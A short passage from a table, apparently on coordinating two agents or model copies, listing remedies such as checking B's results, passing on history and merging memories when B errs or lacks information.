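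| B makes real errors | Improve or replace B; check its results; remove its most harmful actions; otherwise let A keep control | Forced handoffs, if B cannot improve; a shared objective |
| B lacks information | Pass on the relevant history or a clear instruction; tell copies their position; merge memories where privacy allows | More practice on the same incomplete inputs; a shared objective |
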